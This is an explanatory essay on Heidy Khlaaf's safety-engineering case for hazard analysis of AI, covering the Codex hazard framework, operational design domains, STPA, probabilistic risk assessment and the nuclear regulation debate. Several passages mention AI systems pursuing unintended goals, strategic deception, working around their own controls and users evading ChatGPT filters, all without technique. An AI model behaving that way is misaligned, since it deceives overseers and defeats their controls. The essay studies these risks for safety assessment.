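# Heidy Khlaaf's case for hazard analysis and safety assurance of AI systems

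## Safety engineering and the hazard analysis of OpenAI's Codex, to 2022

System safety engineering aims to keep systems from harming people, property or the environment. Its practitioners work on aircraft, railways, chemical plants, weapons and nuclear reactors. They look for ways a design could do harm, judge how likely and how serious each would be, and require changes until the remaining risk is tolerable. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argues that developers and regulators should assess AI systems in the same way, for a stated use and against a stated level of tolerable risk. She complains that AI companies have borrowed the field's vocabulary, especially that of nuclear safety, without following its discipline.

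Khlaaf earned a doctorate at University College London in formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. She then evaluated and verified safety-critical systems at the consultancy Adelard, according to USENIX's *Heidy Khlaaf, Adelard LLP*. Her staff profile, AI Now Institute's *Heidy Khlaaf*, lists audits of systems from drones to large nuclear power plants, under standards such as IEC 61508 (for electronic safety systems) and DO-178C (for airborne software). From late 2020 to mid-2021 she was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI, according to AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*, and led the safety evaluation of Codex, its code-writing model. She later directed AI assurance at the security firm Trail of Bits. Since 2024 she has been Chief AI Scientist at AI Now, which studies the AI industry, according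 to Oeko-Institut's *AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications*.

### The basic concepts

A control system that fills a tank with flammable liquid at a chemical plant might malfunction about once a year and let the liquid keep rising. The rising liquid is a hazard, a condition that can lead a system to cause harm. The harm would be a spill and a fire, with a severity ranging from a scorched wall to several deaths. Risk combines the probability of the hazard with the severity of the harm. According to *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, the standard defines safety in terms of risk rather than accidents. A plant that has gone thirty years without a fire may therefore still be unsafe if it has only been lucky.

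To control the hazard, the engineers add a separate sensor and valve that cut off the inflow when the level gets too high. This is a safety function. Each time the liquid rises too far, the plant places a demand on it, and a fire follows only if the function fails at that moment:

accident frequency = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

Suppose society tolerates one such fire in 5,000 years. If the function faces one demand a year, it can fail on at most one demand in 5,000, or 0.02%. Engineers grade these requirements by Safety Integrity Level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For functions that face at most one demand a year, a table from Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists SIL 1 as a failure probability between 1% and 10%. The range for each higher level is a tenth of the one before. The valve therefore needs SIL 3, which covers 0.01% to 0.1%.

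The grade is less precise than the target. A valve that fails on 0.09% of demands also falls within SIL 3, but it would allow a fire about every 1,100 years. The grade also depends on the setting. If the liquid rose too far only once in ten years, the same tolerance would permit the same valve to fail on 0.2% of demands, which is SIL 2. A program does not wear out, and its failure rate cannot be read from a record of broken parts. Software developers instead use more rigorous techniques to meet higher levels, as Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*.

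Even after meeting the target, the owner must make the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable, which is known as the ALARP rule. If a second sensor would reduce the risk further at small cost, the owner should fit one. The owner then presents the reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The tank's safety case would contain the hazards, the tolerated rate of one fire in 5,000 years and the grounds for it, the valve's test records, and the reasons for not reducing the risk further. An inspector can dispute any of these separately.

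### Testing Codex before looking for its hazards

Codex was a language model that OpenAI trained further on public code from GitHub so that it could write programs from requests in English. (OpenAI later gave the same name to a coding agent.) Customers used it through GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as a programmer types, or through an API, which let their own software send it requests. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin et al., 2022) described how OpenAI assessed the risks of offering such a model. Khlaaf and Pamela Mishkin were the primary authors, and Joshua Achiam, Gretchen Krueger and Miles Brundage were co-authors.

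A hazard analysis is a systematic search for hazards, their causes, their effects and the controls on them. Traditional risk assessment assumes some knowledge of a system's capacities, limits and failure modes. Someone who analyses a tank, for example, already knows what its valves do and how they break. Nobody had such knowledge of language models like Codex, so Khlaaf and colleagues evaluated capabilities before assessing risk, an order they concede "may seem counter-intuitive". The test results informed their estimates of probability. If a hazard requires a skill that the model lacks, assessors can call it improbable.

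Khlaaf and colleagues wanted to know how demanding a request Codex could satisfy, relative to a human developer. The usual measures of code were of little help because they describe the program produced. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program, and algorithmic complexity measures how its running time grows with its input. The team therefore graded the requests. A high-level request states an intention and leaves the program's structure open, while a low-level one fixes so much that a single function may satisfy it. Requests also differ in the reasoning they require, and for this the team adapted properties from formal specification, the precise mathematical description of what a program must do.

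| Kind of reasoning | What Codex could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Related variables | Handle two or three | Handle four or more, even in fairly short requests |
| Past and future states of a program | Avoid a division by zero; leave a loop at the right point | Meet more complex and unusual specifications |
| Concurrency (processes that run at the same time) | Nothing that required synchronization | Share time fairly between processes, or coordinate them |
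| Nondeterminism (different outputs from the same input) | Generate random numbers; write standard machine-learning code | Get uncommon requests reliably right |
| Program architecture | Write one function or module | Design a system of several modules, such as one for an aircraft |
| Information flow (keeping secret inputs out of public outputs) | No building blocks for it | Write complex cryptographic algorithms |

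Changing one word in a request often determined whether Codex wrote correct code. Codex did well on common exercises but badly on unfamiliar problems of similar difficulty, and it sometimes called functions that did not exist. Khlaaf and colleagues describe these results without giving pass rates, and acknowledge that a human expert had to interpret and classify the outputs. Their descriptions were enough to distinguish a model that could design an aircraft's software from one that could not, but they are a poor baseline for measuring smaller improvements in later models.

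### Severity, frequency and the decision table

After describing the model's capabilities, the team looked for hazards from six sources: applications, alignment (here, whether the model does what its user intends), system design and implementation, regulatory and legal oversight, defense and security, and economic and environmental impacts. The range of hazards is much wider than for a tank. It includes the loss of programming jobs, unclear liability when the model reproduces licensed code, and programmers trusting the suggestions so much that they stop checking them, which the team called "falling asleep at the wheel".

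Each hazard then needed a severity. Khlaaf and colleagues judged the standard definitions insufficient for language models, and began by defining four losses:

- direct harm, such as injury, damage to property or the denial of an important service;
- incitement, manipulation or radicalization;
- discriminatory harm;
- consequential error, meaning a mistaken judgment that worsens someone's life.

The last of these covers a tool that supposedly detects criminality from a person's appearance, but not a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating.

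The losses fall into four severity classes. Class 1, catastrophic, includes death, permanent total disability and irreversible environmental damage. Class 2, critical, includes permanent partial disability, discrimination or manipulation that may put several people in hospital, and consequential errors that affect many. Class 3, major, includes injuries and consequential errors that affect a few people. Class 4, minor, includes those without long-term harm. The boundaries between classes are unclear because class 1 also lists "direct harm", which is defined to include the suffering that an abusive message causes. Read literally, this puts such a message in the same class as a death. Khlaaf left "direct harm" in class 1 when she revised the table in 2023.

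For frequency the team used five classes, from A (frequent) to E (improbable), which it took from MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's system safety standard. Severity and frequency together form a code, the Hazard Risk Index. A hazard with code 2B, for example, is critical in severity and probable in frequency. Each code has a decision attached:

| Frequency | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Major | 4 Minor |
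|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable with review |
| B Probable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| C Occasional | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable |
| D Remote | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable |
| E Improbable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable |

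"Unacceptable" means that operations must stop until someone fixes the problem. Upper management accepts or rejects an "undesirable" risk, and management also reviews any risk marked "review". The table sets the limit of tolerable risk, as the figure of one fire in 5,000 years did for the tank, but without using a number.

### Two entries from the analysis

In an entry on biased code, a developer uses Codex to write a program that classifies people by gender, race or another sensitive characteristic. Codex suggests code that assumes only two genders, and the finished application misgenders some people. The team rated this 2B, unacceptable, and noted that the distribution of the harm mattered as well as its severity and probability, since it falls on particular groups. The proposed controls were policies on use and access, blocking some completions, documenting the model's limitations, and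 curating its training data. With these in place, the harm is as severe as before but only occasional. The rating becomes 2C, undesirable, and upper management still has to decide whether to accept it. Another entry, on Codex's tendency to continue buggy code with more bugs, also moves from 2B to 2C.

The other entry concerns weapons and aerospace systems. The hazard is that someone gives Codex a high-level specification for such a system, Codex produces part of the software, and a malicious group then easily builds what previously took the resources of a state. People could die, so the severity is 1. The team set the frequency at E because Codex could not produce such software. A code of 1E is acceptable with management review. Limiting the rate of requests and the generation of helper functions changes the code to 3E, which is in the same category in the table, so these controls do not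 affect the decision.

Khlaaf and colleagues do not explain the change from 1 to 3, which is hard to follow. A limit on requests would normally make misuse rarer or slower, and it is not obvious why it should make a completed weapon less deadly. However, frequency was already in its lowest class, so any improvement could show only in the severity.

All these ratings are expert judgments. The team used verbal classes because quantitative data were not always available for such a new kind of system, and it recommended that specialists in safety, policy, security, engineering and law make the assessment together. It also said that how much each control lowers a rating is an open question, so the second code in each entry is a forecast. A manufacturer can operate valves of one type thousands of times and count the failures, but the B in 2B is not based on any such count. A rough judgment may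 be good enough for comparing hazards and deciding which to tackle first, which is the main use Khlaaf and colleagues make of the index, but it would be weak evidence in a safety case.

Khlaaf and colleagues recommended using ALARP to choose controls, weighing the safety benefit of each against its cost. They did not estimate costs or rank the controls, because they held that both depend on the particular system. Developers could use some controls immediately, such as highlighting generated code so that users check it, running existing analysis tools on it, or waiting for a user to type "fem" before offering "female". Khlaaf and colleagues wanted rate limits as a primary safeguard, even if these disadvantaged legitimate customers, until there was high confidence that other controls had dealt with the hazards. Other measures needed research, such as a model whose output follows the grammar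 of a programming language, which would make the code easier to check.

### How a rating expires

The entry on weapons and aerospace is rated E on the grounds that Codex could not write code beyond "tightly specified, constrained problem instances or narrow tasks". That describes a model of the early 2020s, and the rating depends on the description being accurate.

By 2026 the description was out of date. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how one engineer supervised Anthropic's model Claude while it translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig into Rust. Translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days, with up to 64 instances of Claude running at once, some writing code and others looking for faults in it. One of the reviewing instances caught an error that would have released the same memory twice, after an operation that finishes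 later than the code that starts it. Codex could follow a program through its future states in this way only in short, simple cases. The new version passed Bun's entire existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks, before Sumner merged it. The team fixed all 19 known regressions. Sumner, who works for Bun's owner, Anthropic, estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year.

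This does not show that a malicious group could now obtain a weapon by describing one. Sumner asked for a mechanical translation, so the old program specified nearly everything the new one had to do, and an existing test suite revealed errors. In the terms of the 2022 analysis, the task was tightly specified but neither constrained nor narrow. It spanned a whole system of interdependent modules, whereas Codex had struggled to go beyond one. That half of the reason for the E rating no longer holds, and the other half needs new tests with high-level requests.

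In the decision table, raising the frequency by one class changes 1E to 1D, which is undesirable, and raising it by two changes it to 1C, which is unacceptable. If the assessors still credit the controls with reducing the severity to 3, the same increases lead only to 3D, which is still acceptable with review, and 3C, which is undesirable. Whether operations had to stop would therefore depend on the least explained judgment in the entry. The controls are also out of date. Sumner's port used 690 million output tokens (short pieces of text), and a rate limit strict enough to prevent someone from building a large system would also have prevented the port.

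Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that the risk from safety-critical uses was not high for the current Codex but might increase as the model advanced, and they relied on continuous evaluation of its capabilities to check the controls for that hazard. At the end of the paper, they call for ongoing evaluation, including in specific contexts of use and in the real world. Plant inspectors repeat tests because valves wear out, but an AI model needs repeated evaluation mainly because its developer replaces it with a more capable one. A hazard that assessors once dismissed as improbable can then be rated a higher risk, even if the product has no fault.

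### Adoption by other labs

AI Now Institute, Khlaaf's employer, describes the Codex framework in its profile of her as "now a de facto methodology used across AI labs", but names no lab and cites no document. The claim is more plausible for the framework's testing of what a model can do, because AI developers' later safety policies do begin with such tests. Khlaaf later criticized this practice when the tests weren't tied to a particular use. AI Now offers no evidence that labs adopted the more distinctive parts of the framework, such as the index, the decision table and the separate entry for each hazard with its controls. Khlaaf herself wrote in 2023 that the details of how to apply the 2022 method across many applications were "unclear", and that its hazard sources were too general to guide a systematic search. Other labs would almost certainly have had to work out those details before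 using it.

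## The 2023 Trail of Bits paper: safety is not alignment, and risk depends on use

In March 2023 Khlaaf, by then at Trail of Bits, extended the Codex method to AI systems in general. She argued that AI developers had confused making a system do what people want with making it safe, and that nobody can judge a system's risk without saying where and how people will use it.

### Alignment as a requirement

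Khlaaf quotes a definition of value alignment as designing AI systems so that their goals and behavior match human values throughout their operation. Engineers use the term "system requirement" for a statement of what a system should do to satisfy the people it serves, so she classes alignment as one kind of requirement. She uses "safety" to mean preventing a system from harming its surroundings. Engineers therefore have to ask what harm could follow when the system meets its requirements, as well as when it fails to.

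If an automated taxi drives fast because its passenger wants to reach the airport quickly, it satisfies the passenger but endangers the cyclist in the next lane. A safety engineer would require a minimum distance from cyclists, even though the passenger never asked for one. Khlaaf writes that developers who equate alignment with safety "abdicate safety". Human values, properly understood, arguably include the cyclist's life, but she argues that a risk assessment is necessary however good the intent, because complex systems built to well-meant specifications still cause harm that nobody explored.

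In 2022 the Codex team listed alignment among its six sources of hazards, but in 2023 Khlaaf wrote that alignment should not even count as a subset of safety. She still refers assessors to the 2022 list as a preliminary breakdown.

Alignment researchers can answer, with good reason, that a system pursuing goals nobody intended is a hazard by Khlaaf's own definition, because it is in a condition that can lead to harm. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes this view. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, quote its statement that people may lose the ability to direct or shut down a model because of "misalignment with human intent or values". Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, also include emergent goals and strategic deception among the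 hazards that assessors should examine. Neither text is a reply to Khlaaf.

Her definition of safety allows for this answer because it covers harm from failures "arising in an attempt to meet said intent", and a model that has learned the wrong goal has failed in that way. Misalignment therefore belongs on the list of hazards, where the Codex team had put it. Her narrower claim still holds. An aligned system can do harm, so evidence of alignment cannot replace a hazard analysis. She does not discuss systems that work around their own controls, which a mechanical part such as a valve does not do. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the assessor's task to modeling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

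### Methods borrowed from hardware and security

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list what each part of a machine does, how it could fail, and the causes and effects of each failure. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. To build a fault tree, they start from one unwanted event, such as a fire, and work back through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it.

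Khlaaf objects that these methods assume random failures. A pump's bearings wear out at a rate its maker can measure, but software fails systematically. In her example, two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) wrongly access the same variable. Every copy of the program has this fault until someone changes the design. She adds that an analysis of parts misses harm that arises when every part works. She cites Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which gives the example of software that predicts crime. Its developers may remove bias from its outputs, but officers who use it can still make more arrests in neighborhoods they already over-police, and those arrests become training data.

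Some evidence suggests that FMEA is more useful than this implies. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied it to the development of a text-to-image model, drawing on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who build or evaluate such models. They found 22 possible failures in the preparation of training data alone, 12 of them with clear social or ethical implications. For example, a filter that removes non-English text may also remove new English words used by particular social groups, so the model wouldn't know the vocabulary of artists from those groups. The analysts found this by asking how each step could go wrong, which didn't require failure rates. Khlaaf's objection is therefore stronger against scoring failures than against looking for them, and she herself keeps FMEA for hardware parts within a wider assessment.

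Khlaaf has a different complaint about methods from cybersecurity. Security engineers use threat modeling to work out how an attacker could damage a system or steal from it, whereas safety engineers try to stop the system from harming its surroundings. A secure chatbot can still give dangerous medical advice. Khlaaf nevertheless wants threat modeling included in safety assessments, because an attacker who manipulates a model can make it harm other people.

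In cybersecurity, "red teaming" is a staged attack that tests whether an organization can detect and respond to a real one. AI developers use the term for probing a language model until it produces harmful outputs, and then updating the model. Khlaaf considers this closer to boundary or stress testing, in which engineers try extreme inputs to find unknown failures. She worries that calling it red teaming suggests a rigor that the exercise lacks.

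### What carries over from existing standards

In *We need a new way to measure AI security*, its announcement of the paper, Trail of Bits wrote that applicable techniques "already exist; they just need to be adapted". That line makes it easy to take all this as advice to adopt the safety standards of older industries.

In the paper, Khlaaf builds on MIL-STD-882E, from which she takes the Hazard Risk Index, but she names two obstacles to using such methods for machine learning. First, it is hard to set a tolerable level of risk for failures that are new and vary from one run to the next, because nobody can quantify them the way engineers quantify a valve's failures. Second, many of the techniques that give engineers confidence in software do not transfer to models, including formal verification, comprehensive testing and static analysis (checking code without running it). These techniques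 assume that a program's design determines what it does. The design of a machine-learning model, she writes, "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". A developer could therefore comply fully with IEC 61508 and still not know how the model will behave.

She would apply the same rigor to the data, with records of where they came from and how developers processed them. The old standards remain useful for the ordinary software around a model. She mentions a case where an invalid number in such code caused uncontrolled acceleration.

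### The operational design domain

Khlaaf takes her main proposal from automated driving. An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in snow, so its maker states the roads and weather it is built for, and assessors look for hazards against that description. Existing ODDs dealt with matters such as roads and weather. For AI systems in general she proposes five categories:

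- **Application or domain:** the field of use, with 17 examples from arts to defense.
- **Users and agents:** everyone from the end user to the people whose data trained the model. She lists nine roles for a "human in the loop", because developers often cite human oversight without saying what the person is there to do.
- **Vector:** the part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads, such as a sensor, the training data or the interface.
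- **Protected characteristics:** age, race, disability and others, since much of the known harm from AI falls on particular groups.
- **Assets:** what the organization has to protect, including data, computing power and money.

A model that people use in several domains needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for certifying "generic" vehicles. She thinks it is unproductive to insist on first working out how to evaluate a general model for every conceivable task.

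Khlaaf's advice to the US government follows from this. In *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, she told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration that auditors should be independent and should test specific claims about a system, using benchmark scores only as evidence for or against those claims. She recommended that AI rules mostly follow those of the sector where the system is used, with new rules for new harms such as discrimination in facial recognition. She also said legislatures and regulators should help decide how much risk is tolerable, since otherwise developers' own thresholds apply by default.

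Khlaaf opposed a general license for AI. She wrote that AI systems have no unique software components, so a licensing scheme for them would heavily impede software as a whole. This is hard to reconcile with her point in March that established techniques fail for machine learning because its behavior is learned, which implies that AI systems can be unusually difficult to assure even if their components are ordinary. Her argument works against a license that covers everything called AI, but it is weaker against one limited to a few very capable models.

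### The skin-cancer entry

In the appendix Khlaaf fills in one row of a template for a neural network that classifies images of skin:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard source | System design, at the stage of model training |
| Hazard | The data do not properly identify or represent some groups of people |
| Trigger event | Someone uses the classifier on non-white skin |
| Application/domain | Human health |
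| Users/agents | End user |
| Vector | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Race |
| Assets | Data |
| Potential effects | A higher risk that the classifier misses a cancer or calls it benign |
| Hazard Risk Index | 2B |
| Recommended mitigations | (blank) |
| Index after mitigation | (blank) |

The hazard exists once the developer has trained the model, but it does harm only when the trigger event occurs. The five ODD fields record where the system is used, who uses it, where the fault entered, whom it affects and which asset is involved. In the 2022 decision table, a 2B risk (critical, probable) is unacceptable.

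Both halves of the index are open to question. Class 2 covers mistaken judgments that affect many people, but a missed skin cancer can kill, and death belongs in class 1. The choice of class does not affect the first decision, because 1B is unacceptable too. But it would matter if better data later made the error only occasional, because 2C would go to upper management for a decision, while 1C would still require operations to stop.

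The example gives no evidence for the B, which depends on details that the terms "human health" and "end user" leave out. A dermatologist who uses the classifier as a second opinion and biopsies anything doubtful will miss fewer cancers than people who let a phone app decide whether they see a doctor. These two uses should have separate entries. Khlaaf invites assessors to refine the categories this way, but the example does not do so.

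She tells assessors to recalculate the index after each set of mitigations until no undesirable risk remains. The example leaves the last two fields blank, so it never shows a risk being reduced. A developer might add images of darker skin and then measure the share of cancers missed for each skin tone. Those measurements would also provide some evidence for the frequency class.

### Probability without data

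Khlaaf says that estimating likelihood is beyond the paper's scope and calls it an open problem. This is a large omission, because a hazard can't be given a risk index without an estimate of its frequency.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, finds the same weakness in risk matrices generally. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, she writes that likelihood is "impossible to predict with any accuracy". Historical data describe past systems, and people usually build a new system because the old ones no longer suffice. Even MIL-STD-882E makes an exception for software, requiring assessors to consider how much control the software has over the hardware rather than rely on severity and probability alone. Khlaaf's index keeps probability for AI models, where the reasons for an exception seem at least as strong.

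She also describes the index as a product of probability and severity, but the classes are only ranks, and the scale doesn't measure how much worse class 1 is than class 2. This matters little for the index, because assessors look up a code such as 2B in a table instead of multiplying. It matters more in FMEA, where assessors multiply scores for severity, likelihood and detection. A failure with scores of 10, 2 and 2 gets 40, and one with scores of 2, 5 and 5 gets 50, so a rare but severe failure can rank below a minor one that happens more often.

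*A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis that Leveson supervised, offers an alternative to the military matrix, using the effectiveness of mitigations in place of probability. Engineers can at least inspect and test a safeguard, but judging how well it will work against a more capable model may be as hard as estimating probability.

### Agents without a fixed domain

A method that starts from how a system will be used is hardest to apply to general-purpose systems. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about FMEA and a newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The practitioners welcomed the structure, but asked how either method would work for a system with no defined application or with many. Software agents make the problem worse because an agent may write code,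 handle customer data and send payments in a single task.

Khlaaf replies that each intended use needs its own assessment, and that a developer who cannot describe the use has no basis for calling the system safe. This takes considerable work, because she asks assessors to go through every subcategory and consider how they interact. Within a single domain, her eight kinds of user, six vectors, 19 protected characteristics and seven assets allow 6,384 combinations, though many will be irrelevant to a given product.

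A domain can also be too narrow. Wisakanto and colleagues warn, in discussing safety cases, that assessors may choose a convenient context smaller than the one in which people will really use the system, and so leave some risks out of the assessment. An ODD protects people only if something keeps the system inside it. A writing assistant is easier to repurpose than an airliner, because a customer can use it as a medical adviser just by asking it a question. For such products, the assessment has to include foreseeable use outside the domain, or the developer has to block that use.

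### STPA and probabilistic assessment of frontier AI

Khlaaf recommended complementing hazard analysis with STPA, a method Leveson developed, for harms that arise from interactions between parts. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller gets. For every command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it at the wrong time, or applied it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they look for causes. For example, even if every part of a chemical plant works, the order to close a valve might come too late because the operator must first telephone a manager.

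In the study of text-to-image models, Rismani and colleagues used STPA to find organizational faults that they had not found with FMEA, such as a responsible-AI team giving its filtering requirements to the product team too late. The comparison is only suggestive, because the same author led both analyses and nobody on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) cited Khlaaf's recommendation and found that the leading AI companies' safety policies mentioned workshops and expert discussions but described no systematic way of finding hazards. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent working inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They set aside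 FMEA and fault trees because these methods trace accidents to the failure of single parts, which is much the same reason Khlaaf gives. To address the problem of the missing domain, they drew the system's boundary around the whole company.

The published policies named someone with authority to widen an agent's deployment but nobody with authority to narrow it. A correct order to stop the agent could still come too late. Safeguards could also weaken through ordinary use, as exceptions accumulate or a new model replaces the one they were set up for. Testing the model alone would reveal none of these problems, which supports Khlaaf's insistence on assessing the system in its setting. However, Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that these problems occur in any real company, and one of their methods assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the controls. Barrett and colleagues,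 who turned STPA into a set of prompts for analyzing loss of control, leave out alignment. These methods are therefore still largely untested on the case that alignment researchers worry about most.

STPA does not rank the hazards it finds. Carlucci and colleagues declined to do so, because without operating data any estimate of likelihood would give a false impression of precision. Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear power and aerospace, is meant to supply such estimates. Analysts break an accident into a sequence of events, give each a probability, and combine them:

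accident frequency = frequency of the first event × probability that safeguard 1 fails × probability that safeguard 2 fails, given that safeguard 1 has failed

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted this to AI. Assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of action, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. Because there are few past failures to count, they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the assumptions behind each choice. Regulators can then dispute those choices, but the uncertainty grows quickly. If an analyst knows each of the three factors above only to within a factor of ten, the result could vary by a factor of a thousand.

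Leveson (2026) raises a more basic objection in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, arguing that fault trees and standard probabilistic assessment rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. A calculation cannot include a sequence of events that nobody thought of. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how the nuclear industry combines probabilistic assessment with deterministic analysis, in which engineers check a plant against a fixed set of accidents without estimating how likely each one is.

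AI developers have no comparable settled practice. The EU's Code of Practice requires "state of the art" risk modeling without defining that term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is.

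## The dispute over comparing AI with nuclear technology, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders asked governments for strict control of future AI systems, citing nuclear technology as one model. On May 16 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Altman was less definite in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), which asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements".

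On May 22, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority for the most capable AI systems, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joined other AI executives and scientists in signing a one-sentence statement, which appears in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

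### Khlaaf's argument in TIME

That October, in the TIME essay *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Khlaaf (2023) accused the labs of contradicting themselves. They described future AI as dangerous enough to need licensing like that of nuclear plants. Yet they resisted the EU's draft AI Act, which was far less demanding than nuclear rules, and held that their existing systems were not high-risk.

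Khlaaf argues against this from the safety engineering principle that small failures can combine into a catastrophe. Nuclear regulators control every component of a plant, down to the concrete, even though no single component could cause a nuclear catastrophe. She gives the example of a timing bug that contributed to the 2003 blackout of the northeastern United States. If today's models are the foundation of a future general intelligence, as the labs often imply, then she sees discrimination, cheap disinformation and cheap cyberattacks as the small failures. She argues that labs that cannot control or measure what produces these harms have no grounds for thinking they could control larger ones, and that regulators should therefore start with current systems.

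She adds that scientists studied nuclear catastrophe closely even during the Manhattan Project, whereas nobody has a scientific basis for saying how or when artificial general intelligence will emerge, if it ever does.

### Did the labs contradict themselves?

OpenAI's position in 2023 was consistent on its face. It wanted strict control of AI above a threshold of capability, and no licenses or compulsory audits below it. Similarly, a government can require a license for a reactor but not for a smoke detector, even though many smoke detectors contain radioactive material. OpenAI also wrote that the risks of AI systems at the time needed mitigating, but judged them comparable to those of other internet technologies.

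Khlaaf quotes OpenAI's view that the international agency should not deal with "issues that should be left to individual countries", and reads this as an attempt to separate existing harms from existential risk. She leaves out the end of the sentence, which gives "defining what an AI should be allowed to say" as an example of such issues. In the full sentence, OpenAI divides work between international and national authorities, which is compatible with regulating present harms.

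She also repeats Altman's warning that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act. Altman said this on May 24, 2023 and withdrew it two days later, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). Her essay, published five months later, does not mention the reversal.

TIME itself had published better evidence for her charge. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used documents that the magazine had obtained from the European Commission to describe a white paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk "by itself", although people could use it in high-risk ways. This is close to Khlaaf's view that risk depends on use, and a company that held it consistently would accept strict rules for the risky uses. But OpenAI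 also sought exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions for a person to check. These uses are fairly mild, and OpenAI later supported a separate category for powerful general models, with lighter duties. Even so, it was asking for lighter rules on the general model and some of its applications, while the strictest rules it proposed in public were for systems that did not yet exist.

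### From small harms to large ones

Nuclear history offers good support for the principle that small failures compound. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Guerra and Khlaaf describe how the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 grew from minor equipment failures. The operators lacked the information to diagnose them and deliberately suspended their most essential safety system. Four years earlier, a federal study had ranked that type of accident among the most probable.

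Engineers could make that forecast because they had traced a path from a fault to a meltdown. The principle is a reason to look for such paths, but it does not show that every fault has one. A hiring model that rejects women does serious harm, yet Khlaaf describes no sequence of events that leads from it to a catastrophe.

Her inference is stronger when two harms depend on the same safeguard. Perrigo notes that users could get around ChatGPT's filters to obtain phishing emails or recipes for dangerous substances. A developer whose filters fail on the emails has evidence that they may fail on the recipes. Discrimination is weaker evidence. It may persist because people disagree about what is fair, or because nobody makes the developer fix it. An assessor would have to determine which safeguard failed to prevent each present harm, and whether the larger danger depends on the same safeguard.

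The argument also creates a problem for Khlaaf, because if nobody can trace how AI failures cascade, nobody can rule out a very large cascade. Yet she calls the extinction risk hypothetical and complains that it has taken over regulators' efforts. She could reply that regulators have limited time and should spend it on documented harms, but that judgment about priorities gets harder to defend as models improve. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, observes in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from hardly being able to program to producing most of the big AI developers' software. In September 2026 Anthropic researchers publicly warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported. But a warning is not the accident sequence a nuclear engineer would want, so Khlaaf's complaint still has force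 on that point.

### Nuclear rigor without a general license

Khlaaf wants the labs to take the nuclear analogy "to completion", but she opposes a general license for AI. She had already argued to the US government that AI has no unique software components, and she adds that a license would reserve basic building blocks for "a privileged few".

Nobody may run a nuclear plant without a license, whose conditions include ALARP as a legal duty. Khlaaf's two positions are compatible if regulators license each use of AI. A hospital's diagnostic system would then need approval, as a power plant does, while the language model inside it would not. This fits her 2023 proposal to assess each intended use separately. But she also presents nuclear controls on individual components, including uranium and plutonium, as an example to follow. Applied to AI, that would favor checking the model itself before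 anybody builds a product on it, which is close to what Altman proposed.

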